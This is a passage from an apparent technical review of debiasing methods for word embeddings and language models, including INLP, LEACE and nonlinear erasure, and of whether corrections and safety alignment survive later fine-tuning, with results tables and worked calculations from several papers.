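Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured this indirect bias systematically. They tested the hard-debiased embeddings and a second set, GN-GloVe, whose developers had changed the training to concentrate gender information in one number per word, which users could then drop. They left out words that are gendered by definition. For each remaining word, they used its component along "he" minus "she" in the original embeddings as a measure of its original gender bias, then tested how much of that bias was still detectable in the debiased embeddings.

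They ran several tests:

- **Clustering.** They took the 500 words with the strongest male lean and the 500 with the strongest female lean, and had a standard algorithm sort the 1,000 arrows into two groups without any labels.
- **Classification.** They took the 5,000 most biased words, trained a nonlinear classifier to predict the old lean from 1,000 of them, and tested it on the other 4,000.
- **Neighbours.** For each word they counted how many of its nearest neighbours had a male lean, and correlated that with the word's own old lean.

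| Test | Original | Hard-debiased | Standard GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the old lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on unseen words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Guessing would give about 50% in the first two rows. After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer nearer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Male names were also still associated with career words, and female names with family words, on WEAT, the association test of Caliskan-Islam and colleagues.

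The clustering figure probably overstates how much stereotype is left. The most female-leaning words include "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-leaning include "rookie" and "training camp". An embedding with no gender information would presumably still group words about clothes and babies separately from words about sport. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made the same point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean male but are similar for good reasons. The figures for professions are better evidence, and hard debiasing did weaken the correlation there somewhat.

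The harm that worries Gonen and Goldberg hardly depends on why the words are grouped together. A program that screens job applications, trained on past decisions that favoured men, can learn to mark down applications containing words from one group without ever using "he" or "she".

### How far a projection moves other words

How much a word vector changes when g is projected out depends on its cosine with g, which explains why the gender lean survives and how large the side effects are. A vector of length 1 whose cosine with g is c loses c² of its squared length. With c = 0.3 it loses 9%, and its length falls to √0.91, about 0.954. With c = 0.1 it loses 1%. Across 327 occupations, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average absolute cosine of 0.08, which corresponds to a loss of roughly 0.6%. Two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of nearly 0.05, so a typical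 occupation had only a modest gender component to begin with.

If two words have gender components a and b, projection reduces the squared distance between them by (a − b)². In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) use this to show that the distance itself changes by at most |a − b|, which they present as reassurance that projection does little damage. But the bound also means that two words with equal gender components stay exactly as far apart, so projection cannot break up a cluster of female-leaning words.

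Rescaling the arrows to length 1 alters this slightly. If the two words had a cosine of s, their new cosine is

(s − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose "nurse" and "caregiver" each have a gender component of 0.3, and their cosine similarity is 0.60. After debiasing, the cosine is 0.51/0.91, or 0.56, and they remain close neighbours. Suppose "receptionist" and "softball" also have gender components of 0.3 but a cosine of only 0.13. Debiasing lowers it to 0.04/0.91, or about 0.04. Projection can therefore remove most of a weak link that is due to gender alone, like the one Bolukbasi and colleagues noticed, and barely affect the strong links that determine a word's nearest neighbours, so both papers can be right about the same embeddings.

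Removing more directions increases the loss. If the directions are at right angles to each other, a word vector loses a fraction of its squared length equal to the sum of its squared cosines with them. A vector with no special relation to the k removed directions in a d-dimensional space loses k/d of its squared length on average, so a method that removes hundreds of directions changes nearly every word vector a little.

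### Projecting again and again

Ravfogel and colleagues thought that one direction was too few, and that people were bad at guessing the others. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), lets a classifier find them:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the embeddings. A linear classifier gives each number in the embedding a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.
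2. Project every embedding onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of arrows at right angles to its weights. That classifier can now detect nothing.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, project again, and repeat until no linear classifier beats guessing.

Embeddings in that final state are *linearly guarded*. On GloVe embeddings, 35 rounds of INLP reduced how accurately a linear classifier could tell male-leaning from female-leaning words from 100% to 49.3%. Letting a classifier choose the directions worked much better than defining them with hand-picked pairs, with accuracy falling to 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP but only to 80.7% after removing ten hand-picked directions.

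INLP also passed most of the tests that hard debiasing had failed. The two clusters no longer matched gender, and the three WEAT associations between names and topics were no longer statistically significant. The type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used now performed at chance, but a small neural network still predicted the words' original gender bias with 85.0% accuracy. Because one nonlinear classifier can fail where another succeeds, a failed attempt to recover gender from an embedding is weak evidence that the information is gone. Gender bias also remained among the words' neighbours, where the correlation for professions fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

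After the projection, most words in a random sample kept sensible neighbours, and agreement with human judgements of word similarity rose on all four tests, in one case from 0.373 to 0.489. Ravfogel and colleagues found this surprising, since projection can only discard information. First names changed more. The nearest neighbour of "Robert" went from "Richard" to "Pattinson", and that of "Sophia" from "Anna" to "Hagia". Such changes would not matter for most purposes, but they show that the projection also weakened an association it did not target, between one male name and another.

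In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) questioned the value of the extra rounds by comparing 35 rounds of INLP with one projection along the line between the average male word and the average female word. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the neighbours of random words less, although INLP achieved better WEAT scores. Each further round also shortens the word vectors, as *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes, and enough rounds would reduce them all to zero.

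A method that works for gender may not work for other groups. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, applied INLP to BERT and to two smaller models trained on about 100 million words. INLP aimed at gender lowered the models' overall bias score, an average of their scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. INLP aimed at race did not lower it and made the models less accurate.

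### The smallest edit that blocks linear classifiers

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explained why a single projection can suffice. It proved that embeddings are linearly guarded exactly when every group has the same average embedding. If women and men have the same average embedding, no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function, including the usual ones. If the averages differ, some linear predictor can do better.

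So an eraser only has to make the averages equal, and LEACE is the formula that does this with the smallest average squared change to the embeddings:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − mean)

In LEACE, W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, P picks out the part that varies together with gender, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The result depends on how the data varies in every direction, whereas hard debiasing uses only g. For two groups, LEACE removes one direction.

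LEACE can remove far fewer dimensions than INLP. In an experiment on 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb, LEACE removed 17 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's embeddings. INLP removed 360 and still had not hidden the categories completely. A vector unrelated to part of speech would lose about 2% of its squared length on average with LEACE and 47% with INLP.

The guarantee is exact, but the embedding can still contain information about gender. Suppose one number in the embedding is −1 or +1 for women and −2 or +2 for men, with each sign equally likely. Both averages are 0, so the number is linearly guarded and ordinary logistic regression learns nothing from it. But a classifier that uses the distance from 0 identifies everyone correctly. Even a simple cut-off at 1.5 picks out half of the men and no women, which the theorem allows because it concerns a predictor's loss rather than every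 possible threshold.

The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the eraser. On new data the averages will differ a little, and the error grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of examples. Further training of the underlying model changes its embeddings, so the old formula no longer fits them. Belrose and colleagues raise the possibility of building erasure into training, but leave open whether the model would then learn to encode gender nonlinearly.

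### What happens when the next classifier is retrained

The most informative test of these methods uses online biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. A classifier predicts the profession from BERT's embedding of the biography. For each profession, researchers measure the difference between how often the classifier is right for women and how often it is right for men. They then combine these differences into one gap, where 0 means the classifier is equally accurate for both.

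| Method | Profession accuracy, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, 300 rounds, classifier retrained | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |
| LEACE, existing classifier | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 |
| LEACE, classifier retrained | 79.3% → 78.1% | 0.198 → 0.158 |

LEACE more than halved the gap and lowered accuracy by two points. When Belrose and colleagues then retrained the profession classifier on the erased embeddings, about two thirds of that improvement disappeared, even though the gender information had not been restored. The new classifier could use whatever remained in the embeddings, and nothing in its training kept it from using the parts that work differently for women and men.

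INLP reduced accuracy more but held up better under retraining. One likely reason it held up is a refinement that Ravfogel and colleagues added for this experiment. In each round, they trained the gender classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession, because a classifier that can't predict gender across the whole dataset may still be able to predict it among nurses, for example.

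He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this problem is unavoidable whenever the erased attribute is associated with the task. Take an extreme case in which 90% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 10% of the men are. Suppose the embeddings contain a "nurse" score that is 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, regardless of gender. The average score is 0.9 for women and 0.1 for men, and linear guarding does not allow that difference. If the eraser is to keep a distance of 1 between nurses and others within each gender, it has to raise all the men's scores by 0.8 relative to the women's:

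| | Other job | Nurse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Men | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The averages now match, but among nurses the score reveals everyone's gender, and men in other jobs score almost the same as female nurses. An eraser can avoid this only by removing the linear signal about who is a nurse. He and colleagues show that a perfect nonlinear eraser would have the same trade-off.

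In all four vision models tested on photographs of faces, the erased attribute remained detectable after LEACE among people who shared the task label. These experiments used images, so they do not measure how large the effect is in text. But the proof applies to embeddings of any kind, and the association it requires is certainly present in text about occupations.

He and colleagues propose a variant of LEACE that equalises the averages separately within each task group. In the example, it would leave the original "nurse" score unchanged, because once the job is known, the score adds no information about gender. This seems closer to what most people want from debiasing. But someone has to name the task in advance and label the data for it, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues hoped to produce embeddings that anyone could use for any task.

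### Erasing gender from nonlinear classifiers too

Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical method could hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the embedding, unless one knew in detail how the data was generated. Two years later, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) still described the task as "largely an open problem" in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*. Progress since then has been quick, at least in experiments.

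Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that a suitable classifier could still partly recover the erased attribute after earlier nonlinear methods, including some that retrain the language model itself. Their method trains a series of small networks to reduce a measure of statistical dependence that also picks up nonlinear relationships. Because it works gradually, they could plot how much accuracy on the main task was lost with each step of erasure. The loss was smaller for embeddings from more capable language models, which separate different kinds of information more cleanly.

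*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) removes gender with even less loss of other information. An encoder compresses each embedding, and a decoder rebuilds it from the compressed version plus the person's gender. Since the decoder receives the gender separately, the compressed version doesn't need to contain it, and a penalty pushes out whatever remains. On the biographies, with BERT embeddings, this method brought the accuracy of gender prediction down to about 56%, roughly chance, and kept about 74% accuracy on professions. At the same level of erasure, Akbari and colleagues' method kept 56% accuracy on professions, or 61% when it could use the profession labels. Belrose and colleagues measured 79.3% profession accuracy before any erasure, so hiding gender from nonlinear classifiers now seems to lower accuracy on this task by about five points,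 although the two set-ups may not match exactly.

*MANCE* (2026) compares the single overall gender direction in language models' embeddings with the direction that matters locally, around each example. The two differed by an average of 52 to 56 degrees. By the same calculation as before, removing the overall direction takes away only about a third of the local direction's squared length, which may help explain why removing a single direction was not enough.

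Simai and colleagues also prove that their method would work perfectly under ideal conditions, one of which is that gender is statistically independent of everything else worth keeping. They acknowledge that this is an idealisation, and small departures from it did little harm in a simulation. But gender is not independent of profession in the biographies, or of much else that people write about. Where the rest of the content reveals gender, an eraser cannot preserve all that content and hide gender completely.

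## Training a corrected model again on biased text

Belrose and colleagues lost about two thirds of their improvement when they retrained only a classifier on corrected embeddings. Developers who adapt a language model to a task tend to train the whole network further, which also changes the parameters that hold the correction. Their new training text may also contain the stereotype that the correction removed.

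In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the idea that stereotypes a model learns in pretraining carry over into its behaviour after fine-tuning, which they call the *bias transfer hypothesis*. If it holds, correcting one pretrained model protects every system that developers build on it. The researchers changed the bias before fine-tuning (upstream bias) and checked whether the bias in the fine-tuned model's behaviour (downstream bias) changed with it.

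### Fine-tuning RoBERTa on biographies and comments

Steed and colleagues used a 125-million-parameter version of RoBERTa for two tasks. The first was to identify a person's occupation from an online biography. The more than 400,000 biographies covered 28 occupations and came from the dataset on which Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE. Steed and colleagues used a version of the dataset without pronouns, so any gender signal had to come from other words, such as "mother". The second task was to decide whether each of nearly 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages was toxic.

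For occupations, they measured upstream bias with sentences such as "she is a nurse" and "he is a nurse". With p for the probability the model gives when it sees the occupation, and π for the probability when the occupation is hidden, the bias is

bias = log(p_she / π_she) − log(p_he / π_he)

Dividing by π stops a pronoun from scoring high just because it is common. If the word "nurse" doubled the probability of "she" and halved that of "he", the bias would be log 4, about 1.39. For each occupation, the downstream measure divides the share of she/her biographies that the classifier gets right (the true-positive rate) by the share for he/him biographies. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment.

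For the comments, RoBERTa filled in the missing word in sentences about people from various groups, and the upstream bias was how negative its 20 likeliest words were. The downstream measure was how often the classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments that mention a group, compared with its overall rate of false alarms. (The formula printed in the paper describes missed toxic comments instead, apparently by mistake.)

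Steed and colleagues changed the pretrained model in several ways. They added random noise to its word embeddings, or discarded pretraining altogether and started from random parameters. They also applied Sent-Debias, a method that extends Bolukbasi and colleagues' projection to models that read whole sentences. It uses principal component analysis to find a few bias directions v₁ to v_k, then subtracts an embedding's components along them:

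h′ = h − γ [(h · v₁)v₁ + ... + (h · v_k)v_k]

The standard method sets γ to 1, which removes the components exactly. Steed and colleagues tried values up to 50. Each component ends up at (1 − γ) times its original size, so γ = 50 reverses it and makes it 49 times as large.

None of this made much difference to the biographies. Sent-Debias reduced the upstream bias as intended, but surgeons with he/him pronouns were still 1.3 times as likely to have their occupation recognised as surgeons with she/her pronouns. Across the 28 occupations, the downstream bias at γ = 50 correlated at 0.96 with the downstream bias of the unmodified model. The table gives the same correlation for the other changes:

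| Change | Biographies | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Uniform noise in the embeddings | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise in the embeddings | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Sent-Debias, γ = 50 | 0.96 | – |
| Equal numbers of she/her and he/him biographies | 0.94 | – |
| Group words removed from toxic comments | – | 0.99 |
| Group words removed from all comments | – | 0.93 |
| Group words removed from all comments, no pretraining | – | 0.09 |

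The gaps between men and women don't seem to have shrunk. The surgeons' gap stayed the same, and the plotted ratios for the other occupations were nearly flat across all values of γ. The correlation alone couldn't show this, because it would stay at 1 even if every gap had halved.

Sent-Debias is also a fairly weak correction, for the reasons that applied to projection in word embeddings. At γ = 50, the upstream scores still correlated at 0.87 with the original ones. The result for Sent-Debias could therefore mean that fine-tuning undid the correction, or that the correction never changed what the classifier relies on. The model without pretraining is a better test because it had no stereotypes to transfer, and its upstream scores were unrelated to the original ones (a correlation of −0.08). After fine-tuning on the biographies, its bias across occupations was almost as large as the pretrained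 model's and followed the same pattern, so the biographies alone were enough to produce the bias.

### A regression and an experiment that disagree

Steed and colleagues then estimated how much of the downstream bias each source could account for. Leaving out the adjustments for model and sentence template, their regression was

log(true-positive ratio) = β₁ × (upstream bias) + β₂ × (share of she/her biographies in the occupation)

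Across all the pretrained versions, β₂ was 0.633, so an occupation with ten percentage points more she/her biographies has a ratio 6.5% higher (e^0.0633 ≈ 1.065). The upstream coefficient β₁ was −0.018. Lowering the upstream bias by 0.3, about the reduction Sent-Debias made for nurses, is associated with a rise of only 0.5% in the ratio. For the unmodified model, upstream bias alone explained 3% of the variation, and adding the share of she/her biographies raised that to 50%.

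Steed and colleagues balanced the fine-tuning data by dropping biographies with the more common pronoun until each occupation had equal numbers of both. The bias hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.94. The 6.5% figure comes from comparing occupations that differ in many ways besides their share of women, so it doesn't predict what happens when someone changes that share. Balancing also doesn't change the wording of the biographies that remain. If women's biographies describe surgery in different words from men's, the classifier can still learn the difference.

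Upstream bias played a larger role in the comments. An increase of 0.1 in negative sentiment towards a group, about one standard deviation, was associated with 3.7% more false alarms, while a ten-point rise in the share of toxic mentions was associated with 6.3% more. Adding noise or skipping pretraining also moved the median bias modestly closer to zero, but the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay", did not shrink and may have grown in some cases.

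The last two rows of the table are the most useful for judging stability. When Steed and colleagues removed every mention of the group words from the comments, the pretrained model kept nearly the same biases (0.93) and classified the single word "gay" as toxic. The comments no longer contained that word, so the association must have come from pretraining, directly or through related words. A model without pretraining lost the pattern entirely (0.09), but even a few mentions of "gay" in the comments brought the bias back. For these words, either the pretraining text or the fine-tuning text could produce the bias on its own, so a correction had to deal with both.

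The paper's main conclusion, that the fine-tuning dataset matters much more than upstream bias, is therefore a little too simple. It fits the biographies well, but in the toxicity task, pretraining looks unimportant only as long as the comments themselves contain the bias.

### Words that stand in for the removed ones

Three of the same researchers and a fourth colleague followed this up in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It* (Panda, Kobren and colleagues, 2022). They suggest that pretraining links a group word to the words that usually appear near it, because the model learns to predict hidden words from the words around them. When someone deletes the group word, those nearby words can act as proxies for it.

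D-BIAS searches the fine-tuning text for words that occur with a group word more often than they would by chance, and hides them along with the group word during fine-tuning. With BERT on the biographies, it lowered the overall gap between men and women from 0.145 to 0.088, but accuracy also fell from 86.0% to 84.4%. On the Wikipedia comments, it cut false alarms by more than 60% for the terms most often flagged, such as "gay" and "homosexual", where hiding the terms alone had not helped.

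The biography comparison makes the proxy explanation less certain. Hiding 30% of all words at random reduced the gap to 0.110, achieving about three fifths of D-BIAS's improvement. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving the classifier less detail to learn from, whichever words are hidden. The toxicity result is harder to explain this way.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of Steed and colleagues' design on BERT. Changing the pretrained model again had little effect on downstream bias. Balancing the pronouns also had little effect. They then looked for words whose embeddings lie close to "he" or "she", checked the list by hand, and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. This reduced the downstream bias of the pretrained model in every occupation. So changing the fine-tuning text can reduce downstream bias, provided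 that the changes alter the words that carry the association.

### A correction that partly carried over

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) reached a more hopeful conclusion in an earlier study, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task with a debiasing method, discarded the final classification layer, and trained the rest of the network on a second task in the ordinary way. The second dataset had a known bias, so the experiment directly tests whether a correction survives further training on biased text.

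For hate speech, they added a penalty on the importance of words that name groups, such as "Muslim". The importance φ of a word is the amount by which the model's prediction changes when one deletes it, and training minimises

classification loss + α × (sum of φ² over the group words in the text)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. For other biases, they trained a second classifier to detect the sensitive attribute (a person's gender, say) from the model's internal representations, and trained the model to make that classifier fail.

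The table shows the bias after the second round. The middle column is the fairest comparison, because its models also had two rounds of training but no debiasing in the first.

| First dataset → second dataset | Measure | Second round only | Two rounds, no debiasing | Two rounds, first one debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab posts → other Gab posts | False-alarm gap (lower is better) | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 |
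| Stormfront posts → Gab posts | False-alarm gap | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| Gab posts → Stormfront posts | False-alarm gap | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| Abusive posts → a different set | Accuracy on harmless African American English (higher is better) | 78.8% | 79.0% | 81.2% |
| Biographies → finding what a pronoun refers to | Gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences (lower is better) | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 |

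The first row is good evidence that a correction can survive a second round of training. Both rounds used posts from the same social network, and the drop from 17.7 to 10.0 is several times the variation between runs. When the second dataset came from a different forum, the further gain from debiasing could be chance (12.2, with a standard deviation of 3.3, against 14.0). Much of the improvement over a single round came from the extra training rather than debiasing. Debiasing during the second round worked much better, with gaps of about 4 or 5 on all three hate-speech tests.

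In the last row, the only one about an occupational stereotype, debiasing undid part of the harm from the first round, but the model still ended up more biased than one that had skipped that round. Correcting several biases at once gave mixed results. A model debiased on both Stormfront and abusive posts showed little or no improvement on Gab, although debiasing on Stormfront alone had helped.

Jin and colleagues looked at why the correction lasted where it did. The penalty had made the group words less important to the prediction and had made that importance less sensitive to small changes in the parameters. Early steps of the second round therefore hardly changed the words' importance, and in the case they plotted it stayed low until the end. Freezing the corrected parameters reduced bias further when the second dataset was Gab, but increased bias on the other two datasets, and the frozen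 models were worse at their tasks. Jin and colleagues suspect that a network with fewer parameters to adjust falls back on simple and misleading cues.

Steed and colleagues regard these results as compatible with their own, since both show that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned in pretraining. The two studies also used different kinds of correction. Sent-Debias shifts word embeddings along a few directions, without regard to the later task. Jin and colleagues retrained the whole network not to make a certain mistake, then tested it for the same mistake on similar material. Correcting stereotypes in a general-purpose model is closer to Sent-Debias, because nobody knows in advance what the later task will be.

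### Why the larger dataset might win

These experiments used small classifiers. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader claim about models that generate text. It argues that any alignment, the later training that makes a model behave as its developers want, is fragile because it uses so little data compared with pretraining. It also argues that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned from the larger dataset, a tendency it calls *elasticity*.

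Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. If a model gives the next word a probability of 1/2, an ideal code needs one bit to record that word, and if the probability is 1/8, it needs three. In general, a word with probability p needs −log₂ p bits, so training a model to predict text is the same as training it to compress text. A model with limited capacity compressing several datasets together saves the most space by fitting the largest one well.

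Suppose "she" follows "the nurse said" 80% of the time in the pretraining text and 50% of the time in a correction dataset a thousandth of the size. The single probability that best compresses the two datasets together is (1,000 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.5)/1,001, or 79.97%, so the correction has almost no influence.

The theorem covers further training on a small third dataset. As that dataset grows, the model's fit to the alignment data changes about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data, up to a constant factor, where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. If the pretraining data were a thousand times as large, the model would lose its fit to the alignment data roughly a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the stiffer one,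 which stands for the larger dataset, stretches less.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- All text consists of two symbols, 0 and 1.
- A model reproduces the probabilities of possible texts perfectly up to a certain length, which increases with the model's size.
- The datasets are independent of one another.
- The probabilities of different texts follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few are very common and most are rare, and this distribution has the same parameters in every dataset.

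Ji and colleagues name the last of these, independence, as the main theoretical limitation. It seems just as doubtful for debiasing, because the correction text would resemble ordinary text in nearly everything except the stereotype.

More basically, the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas fine-tuning comes afterwards and normally doesn't revisit the pretraining text. In the one-parameter example at the start, the old text moved the association only when training on it resumed. Real networks may drift back for other reasons, but the size of a dataset the model is no longer trained on isn't obviously one of them. The 2024 text also uses signs inconsistently, defining the measure of fit so that a higher value means shorter codes but then treating a rise as a worse fit. The theorem is therefore more useful as a source of predictions than as a proof about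 fine-tuned models.

### Tests of resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues derived two predictions. *Resistance* means that training moves a pretrained model away from its original behaviour less easily than it moves the model back. *Rebound* means that the more thoroughly developers have aligned a model, the faster it reverts under training in the opposite direction.

To test resistance, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) on three datasets: general instructions, questions that invite common misconceptions, and safe answers to risky questions. They saved a copy of each model after training on one third, two thirds and all of the data, and had each copy answer new questions. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones (forward) and later copies on the answers of earlier ones (backward), and compared the training losses.

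The backward loss was lower in all 27 comparisons, but the size of the difference varied a lot. For Llama 2 7B on the general instructions it was 0.159 against 0.202, while one pair on the misconceptions was 0.1719 against 0.1721. The consistent direction is unlikely to be chance, but a pull towards pretraining is not the only possible explanation. If the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers, the backward loss would be lower even without that pull.

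The rebound tests trained models on one kind of example and then on its opposite. In one test, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of continuing film reviews in a positive tone, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The other test used safe answers followed by unsafe ones. The models with the most positive or safe training started with the best scores, but their scores also fell fastest, after only a small number of opposite examples. The decline then slowed and levelled off. Ji and colleagues interpret the fast phase as rebound and the slow phase, when the model is close to its pretrained behaviour, as resistance.

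The same pattern appeared in Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and it was stronger in the larger ones. It was also stronger in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, after pretraining on 3 trillion tokens than after 2 trillion. The TinyLlama comparison is more convincing because it varies the amount of pretraining text within one model, as a test of the theory requires.

However, training on negative reviews also teaches a model to be negative, so a falling score can't by itself show that the model is returning to where it started. Ji and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, with negative training first and positive training second, and the effect of the first training again faded quickly. This fits a return to a mixed starting point, but it also fits a simpler account in which a few hundred recent examples have more effect than a few thousand earlier ones.

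None of these tests measured stereotypes, so the results may not carry over. Tone and safety are broad properties of an answer, which a model might switch on or off as a whole, whereas a link between "nurse" and "she" is one of very many associations. If the results carry over, a correction made with several thousand examples could fade after training on a few hundred that contradict it. Training on unrelated text might also weaken the correction, as some evidence suggests it does for safety.

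### Leaving out the examples that do the most damage

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained three chat models on four harmless tasks in a row: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. This weakened the effects of the models' safety training, and the researchers wanted to know which examples were responsible.

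Their measure was the size of each example's *gradient*, which is how strongly the example would change the model's parameters in one training step. They first trained the models on only a fifth of the general instructions. Qwen2.5 7B gave unsafe responses to 18.4% of harmful requests after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7% after training on a random fifth, and 5.8% after training on examples with medium gradients. Training on the large-gradient examples also moved the model's probabilities slightly closer to those of the pretrained model and further from those of the aligned one. This result supports Ji and colleagues' idea better than the film reviews do, because the instructions were not the opposite of the safety training.

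The remedy is to keep only the examples in each batch whose gradients are closest to the median, usually a fifth of them. Averaged over the four tasks, it gave these rates of unsafe responses:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random selection | Medium gradients only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

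The rates vary between stages of training, with standard deviations of up to 23 points, so the individual figures are rough. The ranking is the same for all three models. On a second safety test with Llama, the rate fell from 27.8% to 5.0%. Performance on the tasks stayed about the same or improved. The method uses about 51% more compute.

Bach and colleagues did not measure stereotypes, and none of the four tasks used text chosen for being biased. The method may not protect a stereotype correction, because its filter responds mainly to format. The examples with the largest gradients had very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, which conflict with a chat model's tendency to answer at length.

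Where the filter did respond to a stereotype, it might reinforce it. Suppose a corrected model gives "she" a probability of 0.55 after "the nurse said", and the new text has "she" 80% of the time. In the one-parameter example, the gradient has size 0.45 for each "she" and 0.55 for each "he". The median is 0.45, so the filter would keep only the sentences with "she" and discard those that contradict the stereotype. In a real sentence, one pronoun contributes only a small part of the gradient, so the effect would be much weaker, but nothing in the method would counteract it.

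### Training on the worst-off group

Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, aim at stereotypes directly by changing what the later training tries to minimise. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) divides the examples into groups and minimises the loss of the group that does worst:

choose θ to minimise the largest of the groups' average losses

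If 90% of the examples have a loss of 1 and the other 10% have a loss of 3, the average loss is 1.2, and a model can lower it by improving further on the majority. DRO minimizes only the minority's loss until it falls to the majority's level.

Gandhi and colleagues' version, RobustDebias, adds a small network that groups sentences by their embeddings and gives more weight to kinds of bias that are rare in the data. The method then counts only the largest losses in each group. The training text was 157,076 sentences built from templates about gender, race and religion, such as a question about what someone thinks of a certain type of dad. The models had to guess the hidden word for the person.

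On StereoSet, where a stereotype score (SS) of 50 is neutral, the results were clearly better than with ordinary training on the same sentences:

| Model | SS, ordinary training | SS, RobustDebias | LMS, ordinary training | LMS, RobustDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.2 | 52.3 | 83.8 | 85.4 |
| RoBERTa | 65.1 | 54.9 | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| DistilBERT | 59.2 | 53.8 | 85.6 | 87.6 |
| ALBERT | 62.4 | 55.9 | 87.6 | 87.7 |

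The language modelling score (LMS) did not fall, so the models didn't become neutral by getting worse at English. On CrowS-Pairs, BERT's scores also moved closer to 50 for gender (from 57.7 to 52.3), race (62.4 to 56.7) and religion (65.0 to 50.9). It is less clear why the method works, because making a model equally good at predicting sentences from different groups of examples doesn't require it to assign "he" and "she" equal probability. It is also unclear how much the scores vary between runs, since the paper reports a single training run per method in one place and an average of five in another.

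In these experiments, the correction and the later training are the same step. That helps a developer who wants to fine-tune a model without making it more biased, but it does not show whether the correction would last if another developer trained the model again. The closest test is in an appendix, where Gandhi and colleagues trained the models first on the sentences about gender, race and religion, then on sentences about three other characteristics. They found no considerable difference from training on all six together, and treat this as a sign of stability.

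Corrections look less stable when scores after the second phase are compared with those after the first. With an older DRO method that also uses the largest losses in each group, BERT had an SS of 55.7 after training on gender, race and religion. This rose to 60.6 after a second phase on body type, age and ability, and to 57.9 when the second phase instead covered class, nationality and sexual orientation. With ordinary training, it rose from 59.2 to 64.2 and 60.6, respectively. With RobustDebias, BERT had an SS of 52.3 after training on the original three characteristics alone, and 56.5 or 54.3 after training on all six together, depending on which three were added. If training in two phases really gives the same result as training on all six together, then part of RobustDebias's correction faded too, even though the added sentences were about other groups.

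These figures warrant some caution. Across ordinary training and four older DRO methods, eight of BERT's ten language modelling scores are identical to two decimal places whether training had one phase or two, which would be a strange coincidence for separately trained models. The second phase also used the same kind of template sentences and the same training objective as the first. Gandhi and colleagues did not test ordinary fine-tuning of a model corrected with RobustDebias on text full of the original stereotypes, which the model would probably undergo if the next developer did not know about the correction.

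## How much a bias profile changes with the pretraining text

If a model picks up its stereotypes from the pretraining text, then different text should give it a different bias profile. Yahia and colleagues looked at how far this holds in more than 780 *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model that developers save at intervals during training. They scored them on StereoSet and on a revised CrowS-Pairs with 1,677 pairs. The study compares three sets of models:

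- **Stages of training.** OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, at 92, 61 and 122 points between the start of pretraining and the end of post-training, and the older Pythia 1B at 40 points in pretraining.
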